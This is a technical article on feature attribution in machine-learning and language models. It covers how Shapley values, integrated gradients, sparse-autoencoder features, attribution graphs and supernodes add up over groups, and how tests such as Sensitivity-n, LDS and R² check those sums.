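Documents often contain the same information more than once. Suppose two sentences in a context both give the year in which a bridge opened, and a model answers a question about that year correctly if the context includes at least one of them. Removing either sentence alone doesn't change the answer, so each has a removal effect of 0, but the model can no longer answer correctly if both are removed. Someone who looks only at the separate removal effects would conclude that the model didn't use the context.

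Shapley values handle this case better. Each sentence gets ½, and the two add up to 1, the value of the pair as a block. But as with copied columns, each score shrinks as the number of copies grows, so ten copies could all fall below the cut-off for a list of the most important sentences.

The sum is no longer exact if the answer also needs another fact. Suppose the question is whether the bridge opened before a tunnel, and only a third sentence gives the tunnel's date. The structure is the same as in the earlier model that multiplies a copied input by an independent one. The scores of the two bridge sentences add up to ⅓, and the tunnel sentence gets ⅔. As blocks, the two facts would get ½ each, because they are equally necessary. Repeating the bridge fact therefore lowers its credit, unlike splitting a necessary word into fragments, which raised the word's credit.

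Some of the cheaper methods can miss repeated facts altogether:

- Miglani and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time may not fully capture their interactions, and repetition is an extreme case.
- L-SHAP changes only neighbouring units together. If the two copies are far apart, one of them always remains, so both score 0.
- In C-LIME, if at most two of 50 sentences change at a time, only one of the 1,225 possible pairs removes both copies.
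- A coarse-to-fine method that starts with leave-one-out scores will give two documents 0 if each contains one copy, and it may never look inside them.

A practical remedy is to first group sentences with the same content into one unit. Removing that unit has an effect of 1, as it should. Removing text can't show which copy the model relied on, with or without grouping, because either copy is enough.

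### Adding up over the words of an answer

The output also consists of tokens, so an explanation of a generated answer is a table of scores, with a row for each input unit and a column for each answer token. A reader may want to merge columns as well as rows.

The probability of a fixed answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

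log p(answer) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + …

By linearity, the Shapley values for the whole answer's log-probability are the sums of those for its tokens. Integrated gradients have the same property. Probabilities don't, as a two-token answer shows:

| | First token | Second token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a document | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Probability with the document | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
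| Change in probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Change in log-probability | 0.59 | 0.47 | 1.06 |

The changes in log-probability add up to 1.06. The changes in probability add up to 0.70, but the answer's probability rose by only 0.47.

Captum uses the sum of the answer tokens' log-probabilities when the user supplies an answer. MExGen divides that sum by the number of tokens. The division doesn't change the ranking of input units for one answer, but it makes the scores for a 20-token answer 20 times smaller, so the two tools' scores are not directly comparable.

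A correct total over the answer can hide what happened to its parts. Miglani and colleagues explain the completion "playing golf, hiking, and cooking" in the prompt about Dave, and report these Shapley values:

| Feature | Golf | Hiking | Cooking | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | +0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | +1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | +0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
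| lawyer | +0.76 | −0.20 | +0.03 | +0.59 |
| His | +0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

Palm Coast's effect on golf is the largest in the table, but its effect on the three interests combined is almost zero. Someone studying the model's stereotypes about places would miss this if they looked only at the total. The same goes for the name and pronoun, which both make golf more likely and cooking less likely.

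When Inseq merges the fragments of an answer word, it correctly multiplies their probabilities and adds their cross-entropies (negative log-probabilities). But by default it keeps only the attribution with the largest absolute value, so the result no longer explains the merged word's log-probability.

Inseq also multiplies differences in probability when it merges the tokens of two competing answers. Suppose the first answer's tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and the second's have 0.4 and 0.5. The differences are 0.1 and 0.4, and their product is 0.04, but the answers' probabilities are 0.45 and 0.20, which differ by 0.25.

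Comparing answers token by token is even harder if they have different numbers of tokens. Inseq's tutorial gives the example of "helpful", which may be split into "_hel", "pf" and "ul", and "helpless", which may be split into "_hel" and "pless". It calls such comparisons an open research question. Comparing whole words avoids the need to match their fragments. The analyst can subtract one word's log-probability from the other's and attribute the difference. By linearity, this gives the same result as subtracting the two words' attributions.

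### When the answer contains its own reasoning

Fixing the answer causes a different problem when someone wants to explain only its last sentence. Suppose a prompt gives a price and a quantity, and the model writes "The total is 12" and then "The answer is 12". If we remove the price from the prompt but keep the model's first sentence, the last sentence is still easy to predict. The price appears to have almost no effect on the last sentence, because its influence passed through the first.

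Walker and Ewetz point out that existing methods add up only the direct effects of the prompt on the chosen part of the answer. They instead build a graph that links each generated sentence to all the sentences before it. The weights on these links come from the rescaled averages described above and add up to 1 for each generated sentence. To find a prompt sentence's share, they multiply the weights along each path from it to the chosen sentence, then add up the products.

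In the example, suppose "The answer is 12" gets 80% of its weight from "The total is 12" and 20% from the question in the prompt. "The total is 12" gets half its weight from the price and half from the quantity. The price and the quantity then each get 40%, and the question gets 20%. The direct method would credit only the question.

On the maths problems, Walker and Ewetz measured how many of the necessary prompt sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share. The graph improved this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. It also did better in every comparison in their main deletion tests. Both versions start from the same sentence scores, so the improvement comes from following the paths, not from taking the mean instead of the sum.

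Following paths, however, turns the scores into shares that no longer add up to a change in log-probability, and it removes all negative effects from the graph. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the original numbers, but the results grew extremely large or changed sign, because multiplying attributions along a path multiplies both their sizes and their signs.

The graph may also pass on more credit than it should. In one of Walker and Ewetz's examples, a model lists facts from its prompt, and the graph gives an already listed fact credit for a later item. They interpret this as the model keeping track of which facts it has used. That is plausible, but the graph would produce the same pattern if the earlier item affected only the format of the later one, because it passes any weight on a generated sentence back to that sentence's sources, whatever the reason for the weight.

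### Answers that change from run to run

Some companies provide only a model's text, without probabilities. A method then has to generate a new answer for each reduced prompt and compare it with the original answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several similarity measures for this comparison. BERTScore came closest to reproducing the explanations based on log-probabilities, but the researchers recommend using log-probabilities when available.

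A similarity score describes the new text as a whole, so it is not a sum over the original answer's tokens. It can still serve as v for the units of the prompt, and their Shapley values then add up to v(N) − v(∅). But this requires v(S) to be a single number for each set S, and language models often sample words at random, so the same S can give different scores.

Suppose a prompt has two units, and similarity is 1 if the model gives the original answer and 0 if it doesn't. The model always gives the original answer with both units, never gives it with neither or with unit 2 alone, and gives it half the time with unit 1 alone. The value v({1}) appears in the calculation for both units:

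φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({1})]

If the software generates a new answer each time it needs v({1}), it may get 1 in the first line and 0 in the second. The scores are then 1 and ½, for a total of 1.5, although the output changed by only 1. If it gets 0 in the first line and 1 in the second, the scores are ½ and 0, for a total of ½.

*llmSHAP* (2025) solves this by saving the first answer for each set of units and reusing it whenever that set recurs. If the saved value of v({1}) is 1, the scores are 1 and 0, and if it is 0, they are ½ and ½. Both pairs add up to 1, and *llmSHAP* proves that scores computed from saved answers satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property.

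But saving the answers doesn't remove the randomness. Unit 2 gets a score of 0 in one run and ½ in another. To describe the model's usual behaviour, an analyst has to generate several answers for each set and average their similarities before computing the scores. In this example, v({1}) would approach ½, and the scores of units 1 and 2 would approach ¾ and ¼.

*llmSHAP* reports that the null-player property holds even with fresh answers, but only if adding the unit never changes any observed output. When answers are random, the output can easily change even if the unit is irrelevant, giving that unit a nonzero score by chance. The errors in 50 such scores may cancel when added up, but they can also make a group of irrelevant sentences look useful.

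*llmSHAP* also has a faster version that uses a sliding window, but this version violates both efficiency and symmetry. Windows can break efficiency when, for example, two copies of a fact appear far apart. If everything outside the window stays in place, each copy scores 0, so the two scores add up to 0 even though removing both copies would lose the answer.

Computing the log-probability of a fixed answer doesn't involve generating any text, so it avoids this source of randomness. This is another reason to use log-probabilities where the model provides them.

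### What people think of the highlighted text

Most readers see these scores as colours on a text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 self-described machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company who used language models. The participants saw news articles with machine-written summaries. Colours showed how much each part of an article had contributed to its summary, and participants compared two of these explanations at a time.

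Participants preferred explanations based on BERTScore to those based on log-probabilities and judged them more faithful to the model. This conflicts with the automated tests, in which log-probabilities gave good results on all measures. Participants also preferred C-LIME to L-SHAP, although the two had similar scores in those tests. They showed no significant preference between colouring whole sentences and colouring a mixture of sentences and phrases.

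Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measures perceived faithfulness. A highlight can look convincing because the words also appear in the summary, even if the model relied on something else. The survey also didn't ask participants what they thought the colour of a whole phrase or sentence meant. An experiment could test this by asking people how much the output would change if a highlighted phrase were removed, then comparing their guesses with the phrase's summed score and the actual change.

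## Attributions to learned directions inside a language model

Word scores show which parts of a text affected the output, but not what the model did with them. To study the steps in between, researchers attribute the output to activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for every token at every layer. A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream.

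A single number in an activation, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for learned features, which are directions in the activations that each stand for one concept. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked members of an online group of machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable neurons and features were, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6, and randomly chosen features averaged 52.8.

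### Features, bias and error

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its activation, or how strongly it is present. The bias b is the same for every input. The error term ε is the part of x that the features and the bias do not reconstruct. Training reduces the error but also penalizes the total size of the fᵢ, so only a few features are active at a time. For Pythia-70M, a small open model, Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 times as many features as there are numbers in x.

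Let m be the output to explain, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", and let g be the gradient of m with respect to x. By the chain rule, the gradient for fᵢ is g·vᵢ. Gradient times activation then gives

- feature i: fᵢ(g·vᵢ)
- the bias: g·b
- the error term: g·ε

These add up to g·x, because the parts add up to x. Here is an example with two features and g = (1, −1):

| Part | Vector | Attribution |
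|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (2, 0) | 2.0 |
| Feature 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 |
| Bias | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| Error | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.6 |
| Activation x | (3, 0.5) | 2.5 |

The total, 2.5, is how much m would change from x = 0 if the gradient stayed constant. This linearised total equals the real change only if m is linear between the two points. It includes the error term, without which the features and the bias add up to 1.9. The error makes up 2% of the activation's squared length but accounts for 24% of the attribution, because it points in a direction that matters to the output.

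A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features explain the output. Marks and colleagues tested this by replacing activations with their reconstructions, which leaves out the error. In one residual-stream layer, the error was only 4% of the variance, but dropping it raised the model's prediction loss by 0.55. In one attention layer the error was 17% of the variance, and dropping it raised the loss by only 0.01. (Attention layers matter less to begin with, since the rest of the residual stream stays in place.)

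When an analyst compares two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", each attribution uses the change in a part between the inputs instead of the part's full size. The bias cancels out, but the error usually differs between the inputs, so it has to stay in the sum.

Software can also wrongly give every feature an attribution of 0. This happens if it computes ε as x minus the reconstruction and lets gradients pass through that subtraction. Raising fᵢ then changes the reconstruction and ε by equal and opposite amounts, so x doesn't change and the gradient for every feature is 0. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating ε as a constant.

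### Two features and a threshold

Suppose two features have activations a₁ = a₂ = 1, and the next part of the model computes

f = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1)

The output is 1. The methods give these scores:

| Method | Each feature | Sum | Both as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | ½ | 1 | 1 |

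Removing either feature lowers the output to 0, and removing the other as well leaves it there. Gradient times activation ignores this lower limit because it treats the model as a₁ + a₂ − 1 everywhere, which falls by 2, from 1 to −1, when both features are removed. The Shapley value splits the output equally between the features, since the output is 0 unless both are present. With integrated gradients, both activations rise together and the output stays at 0 until they reach ½, so each feature has a gradient of 1 for only half the path and gets an attribution of ½.

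Gradient times activation perfectly predicts the effect of removing either feature alone, but it is wrong by a factor of two when both are removed. Marks and colleagues compared gradient-based estimates with real interventions one feature or error term at a time, so their results don't show how accurate a group's sum would be. They found the individual estimates generally accurate, except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where plain gradients underestimated the effects and integrated gradients with ten steps did much better.

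As with copied inputs, a score of ½ doesn't show whether the model needs both features. With min(1, a₁ + a₂), either feature is enough, so removing only one doesn't change the output, but the Shapley values and integrated gradients are still ½ each. Gradient times activation gives 0 to both, because the function is flat when both are active.

### Counting the same effect at every layer

A model's inputs don't affect one another, but its internal features do, so adding up their attributions can count the same effect twice. Suppose feature A has activation 1, feature B computes 2A, and the output is 3B, which equals 6. Removing either feature lowers the output by 6, and gradient times activation also gives each a score of 6. Both scores are correct, but they sum to 12 because B passes on A's effect.

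Now let A also affect the output directly, so that the output is 3B + A = 7:

| Where the contributions are counted | Parts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Before B | A: 7 | 7 |
| After B | B: 6, A's direct route: 1 | 7 |
| Both stages mixed | A: 7, B: 6 | 13 |

Contributions can be summed to a total when they cover a complete set of parts at one stage of the computation. The residual stream at one layer, across all tokens, is a complete set because everything later depends on the input only through it. The contributions of that layer's features, biases and error terms therefore sum to the layer's linearised total. Adding the contributions of the next layer's features would count the same influence again.

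Adding a feature's effects over several tokens within one layer doesn't cause this problem. Marks and colleagues do this when their example texts don't share a template, then average over the texts. One layer of the residual stream affects the next both directly and through attention and the MLP, so when they draw connections, they subtract the part that passes through those intermediate components to isolate the direct effect. In the example, A's full gradient is 7 and the route through B accounts for 2 × 3 = 6, so the direct connection gets the remaining 1.

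### Sparse feature circuits

In this research, a circuit is a set of internal parts, and the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. Marks and colleagues looked for circuits behind subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They estimated the effect of every feature and error term, kept those with effects above a threshold, and then set everything outside the circuit to its average value. They measured faithfulness as the share of the model's performance that remained, where 0 means no better than averaging everything and 1 means as good as the full model.

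On average, fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of the performance, while preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the features, because each error term is a whole vector and can carry information that no feature represents. Performance dropped sharply when Marks and colleagues removed the error terms of the residual stream, and less when they removed those of attention and the MLPs. If a circuit includes error terms, a high faithfulness score shows that the account is nearly complete, but people may still be unable to read all of it.

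The circuit they describe in most detail handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where a clause separates the subject from its verb. They group its 86 nodes by role, including features that detect the subject's number, those that detect the start of the clause, and those that promote singular or plural verbs. In the diagram, the shade of each group shows the sum of its members' effects. This sum is correct if the members are all at one stage, but it overstates the group's effect if some of them act through others. The circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so even correct group sums would describe a small part of the behaviour.

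In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues tested a group of features by removing it. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender to predict profession. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and switched those 55 off together. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This is good evidence that the 55 features mattered as a group, and it doesn't depend on whether their separate scores add up.

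### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes an activation, but not how the model computed it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, therefore uses transcoders, which take an MLP's input and predict its output as a sum of learned features. In the paper's cross-layer version, a feature computed at one layer can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

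They trained these dictionaries for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest ones compare as follows:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

When transcoders replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model, its most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard: the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Small errors can also build up from layer to layer.

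To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the match exact by fixing three things at the values they have on that prompt:

- The error at each layer and token, which they add back as a constant.
- The attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others.
- The denominators that the model uses to rescale its activations.

The effect of one feature on another's input is then linear. It equals the source feature's activation times a fixed weight, and an attribution graph shows this number on the edge between the two features. The values on the edges into a feature, which come from earlier features, tokens and error terms, add up to the feature's input before its threshold. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes these direct effects for models that already have transcoders.

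The edges into each feature form a complete sum, but the graph can't explain what it holds fixed, including attention patterns. In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally", but not why attention picked out that word, which is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this made the graphs essentially useless. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of interactions between features.

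Cross-layer features reduce one kind of double counting. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders with a separate dictionary for each layer gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Adding the effects along such a path would count one contribution repeatedly. The cross-layer dictionary collapsed the path into features at the first layer. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph omits. If the original model works that way too, the shorter graph is wrong about the mechanism.

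### How much the error terms carry

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the error terms' share of the influence on the output by tracing that influence backward. They take the absolute value of every edge weight, rescale the weights entering each node to add up to 1, and multiply the weights along each path. A path ends at a prompt token or at an error term, which has no inputs.

In one representative graph, 61% of the influence came from the prompt and 39% from error terms when cross-layer transcoders were used. With separate transcoders at each layer, 37% came from the prompt and 63% from error terms. A more lenient score measures only how much of the direct input to the important nodes is free of error, and here the two types were nearly equal, at 80% and 78%. They differ more on the first score because it traces influence back to its source, and an error can enter at every step. If 80% of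 the input is free of error at each step, only 64% remains after two steps. Cross-layer transcoders have shorter paths, so errors can enter at fewer steps.

Like the sentence graphs of Walker and Ewetz, this method drops the signs, so 39% is a share of total activity, not of the net change in the output. The share also varies greatly between prompts. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph couldn't show how the model came to refuse.

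Graphs shown to readers leave out even more, since most full graphs are too large to view. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on the lenient measure, with deleted nodes counted as errors. The default setting kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70. An analyst who adds up the visible features should therefore show the deleted features and the error terms as separate remainders.

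### Grouping features into supernodes

Even a reduced graph often contains several features that do nearly the same thing. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues combine the three into one supernode.

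Researchers group features into "supernodes" by hand, using criteria that depend on the mechanism they want to illustrate. They may group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar outputs, or have similar connections. A supernode can also include features with unrelated meanings. For example, the supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name.

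Ameisen and colleagues prefer groups whose members affect later nodes with the same sign and promote each other. The same sign prevents cancellation, but members that promote each other create the problem of A and B again. Their rule for the edge from supernode S to supernode T takes this into account:

edge(S → T) = Σ wₜ · A(S → t) / Σ wₜ, with both sums over the members t of T

Here A(S → t) is the total of the edges from S's members to t, and wₜ is the fraction of t's input that comes from outside T.

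Suppose T has two members. The first gets 0.6 of its input from S and 0.4 from other outside features, so its weight is 1. The second gets 0.1 from S and 0.9 from the first, so its weight is 0.1. The edge is (0.6 + 0.01)/1.1, or about 0.55. A plain average would be 0.35, because it would weight both members equally even though the second gets most of its input from the first. The rule adds over the members of S but averages over the members of T, so the edge describes how strongly the groups are connected, not T's total input. Adding such edges along a path doesn't give a group's contribution to the output.

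### Checking the groups by intervention

To test a supernode, Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply the activations of all its features by −1, run the rest of the original model with the attention patterns held fixed, and measure what happens to later supernodes and the output. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote an acronym containing "DA", as expected from the graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, which supports the graph's separation of the paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum.

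The intervention must also avoid double counting. A cross-layer feature contributes to many layers, and a change at one layer may already cause part of the change at the next, so adding the feature's full change at each layer would count that part twice. Ameisen and colleagues instead calculate the changed MLP outputs once, hold them fixed over a range of layers, and let the model respond only after that range.

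These tests support the direction of the effects more than their size. Ameisen and colleagues usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often needed changes stronger than switching a feature off. Suppressing the single feature that promotes an A in second place had little effect at a factor of −1 and a clear one only at −5. Also, if a graph shows feature X exciting Y, and Y exciting Z, then suppressing X will nearly always weaken Y because the test uses the same linear connection as the graph, so only the effect on Z is a real test.

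Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. That is fairly good for individual features. Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how coherent their supernodes are, and left readers to judge the groupings.

### Units that change with the dictionary

A group of features can change with the size of the dictionary because the features themselves do. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They found no feature that was active on all twelve, only features that each promoted "during" on some of them. Features also became more specialized as the dictionary grew, which researchers call feature splitting.

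An important concept can be split across several learned features whose attributions each fall below a threshold, just as a category can be split across many columns. An analyst should therefore group the features before applying the threshold.

In feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some cases of a broad one. Suppose a text about a dog contains an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction at right angles, each with activation 1, and their gradients are 3 and 1. A dictionary can represent the text with two separate features. It can also have a "dog" feature that points along both directions, while its "animal" feature stays silent on dogs:

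| Dictionary | "Animal" attribution | "Dog" attribution | Sum | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| "Dog" absorbs "animal" | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the text perfectly, but training penalizes total activation and so favours absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when the narrow concept never occurs without the broad one, increasing absorption lowers the penalty while reconstruction stays perfect.

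A reader who looked only at the "animal" feature in the absorbed dictionary would conclude that the model had ignored that a dog is an animal. The attributions to "animal" and "dog" add up to 4 with or without absorption, but this total doesn't estimate what "animal" contributes, since it includes the 1 that belongs to "dog".

Using a larger dictionary doesn't settle which units are right. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the features of large ones aren't basic units. They trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and many of those directions broke down into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary. They suggest either finding another way to identify basic units or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

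For a given model, prompt and output, the attributions at one layer add up to the same total, g·x, whichever dictionary an analyst uses, as long as the sum includes the bias and the error. The dictionary only changes how that total is divided, so comparing a feature's score with that of a similarly named feature from another dictionary is risky. Comparing two groups of features is safer only if they cover the same part of the activation.

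### Automatic grouping

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically and found no method that could replace grouping by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is one of several newer systems that try to automate the grouping. For each unit in a graph, it calculates how much every earlier token contributes to the unit's activation and how much the unit contributes to each likely next token. It groups units together only if they are similar in both sets of contributions.

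ADAG replaces negative similarities with 0 and takes the harmonic mean of the input and output similarities, which is 0 whenever either value is. This keeps opposing units apart better than a simple average would. If two units have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.8, their average is still positive, at 0.05. Arora and colleagues tested the method on questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city. With 64 groups, practically none of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10–23% for three standard clustering methods. The groups weren't sharply separated, though. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer units are to their own group than to the next, was 0.19.

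Arora and colleagues used MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in their tests. Neurons reproduce an MLP's output exactly, so there is no error term. The same team had earlier found that neuron circuits were about as compact as circuits of learned features, whereas Marks and colleagues reported a large advantage for features. A different attribution rule may partly explain the conflict. Where the model multiplies two quantities a and b, gradient times activation gives ab to each, so the attributions sum to twice the product. The rule in ADAG halves the gradient at these multiplications, so each quantity gets ab/2, its Shapley value with a reference of zero. The graph still isn't complete, because it drops every neuron whose attribution is below 0.5% of the target.

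When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off whole groups changed this in ways that mostly fit their labels:

| Group switched off | Result |
|---|---|
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "not southern capitals" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

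When Arora and colleagues switched off the other groups one at a time, most had little effect on the top answers. Those groups may still have contributed, since another group may have been enough on its own, as either input can be in the function min(1, a₁ + a₂).

A simpler approach is to give a language model short descriptions of the features and ask it to sort them. The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini, which first groups the 50 most influential features, then assigns the rest in batches of 50 and refines the groups. Its instructions distinguish between features that represent X, features that promote saying X, and features that suppress it. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts that posed the same kind of two-step question. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports that its groups were as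 interpretable as those made by people, according to automated measures.

The instructions also tell the model to leave weak or noisy features ungrouped, which makes the graph easier to read. An additive account still needs a separate row for these features, beside the error terms, because good descriptions of the groups don't show how much of the output the groups leave out.

An automatic label can also sound right even when the group affects the answer only because it contains influential features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a test that suppresses the features labelled with one entity, such as Texas, and amplifies those labelled with another. The test then repeats the intervention with the most influential features in the graph, regardless of label, matched to the same total influence. If both interventions changed the answer in the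 same way, the labels would provide no information beyond the influence scores.

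## Testing whether a group's sum predicts what the model does

An analyst can test a group's sum by changing the group and running the model again. In the three-unit game, the summed score of {1,2} matched neither its removal effect nor its solo effect, and the other sets have similar errors:

| Set | Summed score | Removal effect | Solo effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| {2} | 5 | 8 | 3 |
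| {3} | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| {1,2} | 9 | 12 | 5 |
| {1,3} | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| {2,3} | 13 | 15 | 10 |
| {1,2,3} | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Every sum except the full set's is lower than the removal effect and higher than the solo effect. A real model has too many sets to list, so practical tests sample them.

### Removing n inputs at a time

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, propose a property called Sensitivity-n. Scores R₁, R₂, … have this property if, for every set S of exactly n inputs,

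Σ Rᵢ (over i in S) = f(x) − f(x with the inputs in S set to the baseline)

This is completeness when n is the total number of inputs. When n = 1, each score must equal the effect of removing its input. Occlusion, which removes one input at a time, guarantees this.

Ancona and colleagues prove that five methods, including occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input, all pass the test for every group size n only if the model is linear. The main obstacle is that one number per input can't represent an effect that depends on two inputs together. If the scores pass for n = 1, each score equals the change in output from removing that input alone. They can then pass for n = 2 only if removing any two inputs together changes the output by the sum of their separate changes.

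Some of the methods also pass the test on nonlinear models. For x₁² + x₂² with a zero baseline, occlusion and integrated gradients both give scores of x₁² and x₂², which add up correctly for every set. Gradient times input gives 2x₁² and 2x₂², which are twice the correct values. So a sum can be exact for every set even if the model is nonlinear in each input, as long as v has no interaction terms.

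Since most models fail the exact test, Ancona and colleagues measure how close they come:

1. Draw 100 random sets of n inputs.
2. For each set, add up the scores and measure how much the output changes when all n inputs become zero.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the sums and the changes.
4. Repeat for other values of n, up to about 80% of the inputs, and average over about 1,000 examples.

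Occlusion had the highest correlation for very small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew, and integrated gradients did better on larger sets. In one image of a handwritten zero, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those that integrated gradients ranked highest had the larger effect. A single white pixel in the middle of the digit may matter little even though many of them together matter a lot.

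A shallow network that classified film reviews behaved almost linearly, and all the methods had correlations close to 1 for nearly every n. Its accuracy was 87.3%, the same as that of a more complex recurrent network, so the sums were reliable on this task without any loss of accuracy.

Shapley sums can correlate highly with removal effects and still be the wrong size. In the three-unit game, the correlation is 0.999 for single units and 0.996 for pairs, but every sum is too low. An analyst who wants to tell a reader how much the output would fall should also report the average error.

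### Ranking and predicting random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, test scores for the sentences that a language model had in its context when it wrote an answer. Their linear datamodeling score, or LDS, mixes removals of all sizes. They choose random subsets of sentences to keep, delete the rest, and measure the probability p(S) that the model gives to its original answer. Then

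LDS = rank correlation between p(S) and Σ τᵢ (over i in S)

where τᵢ is the score of sentence i. An LDS of 1 means that the sums put all the subsets in the right order. Converting probabilities to log-odds doesn't change their order, so the LDS is the same on either scale.

ContextCite gets its scores by fitting a linear model to the log-odds of the answer under random deletions. It uses Lasso, which gives most sentences a score of zero. This is suitable because only a few sentences usually matter to any one statement. In one example, 32 deletion patterns were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two of the sentences mattered, and deleting both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects.

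Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries, with two language models. With only 32 model calls, it matched or beat leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradient norms and text similarity. Attention weights scored nearly as well with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini. The LDS somewhat favours ContextCite because it tests scores on the same kind of random deletions that ContextCite is fitted to, whereas leave-one-out scores measure single deletions.

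The LDS also doesn't measure size. Over the eight subsets of the three-unit game, the Shapley sums have an LDS of 0.99, because their only ordering error is placing {1,2} above {3} when the two are tied.

A stricter test uses the size of the errors. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, call it faithfulness:

R² = 1 − Σ (predicted − actual)² / Σ (actual − mean)²

Both sums are over subsets of the inputs and are estimated from 10,000 random subsets. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always predicting the mean, and a negative value means they are worse.

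For the three-unit game, the table compares Shapley values with the additive scores that have the highest possible R²:

| | Actual | Shapley values | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of units 1, 2 and 3 | | 4, 5, 8 | 3.75, 4.75, 7.75 |
| Constant | | 0 | −1.75 |
| Output with {1,2} alone | 5 | 9 | 6.75 |
| Fall when {1,2} is missing | 12 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Output with all three | 17 | 17 | 14.5 |
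| LDS | | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| R² | | 0.75 | 0.93 |

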